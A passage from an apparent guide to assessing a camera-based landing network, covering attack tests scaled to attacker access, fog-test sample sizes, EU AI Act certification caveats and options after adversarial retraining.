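4. **Scale the attack tests to the security assessment.** The table below gives examples.
5. **Repeat the weather tests after any adversarial training.** Use the same images for both networks, so that differences in the scenes don't hide a loss.

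| What an attacker could reach | Attack tests |
|---|---|
| Neither the camera's data nor the scene | Small perturbations, as evidence of stability only |
| The camera's data link | Replayed and replaced video, as well as small perturbations |
| Land that the camera sees on approach | Printed patterns and upright boards, at realistic distances and in different light |
| A copy of the network | The same tests, with attacks designed for that exact network |

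The weather test in step 5 needs more approaches if smaller losses matter. In 500 independent foggy approaches, network A would fail about 5 times and network B about 25 times, a difference too large to be chance. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% would take several thousand approaches.

An assessor should never accept one kind of evidence in place of the other. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that a certificate could make the two kinds hard to tell apart. A certificate issued under the EU's older Cybersecurity Act can count toward the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but the older law's definition of cybersecurity also covers accidental causes. An assessor should therefore check which tests a certificate is based on, and not rely on its title.

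If the retrained network no longer meets the limit in some condition, the developer can narrow the operating limits, train again with a smaller radius, or keep the original network and defend it in other ways. Keeping the original is probably best when an attack would require access to the data link, because authenticating the video does not reduce accuracy in fog. It is a weaker choice when the threat is a pattern in the scene, because the authenticated video would still contain the pattern.
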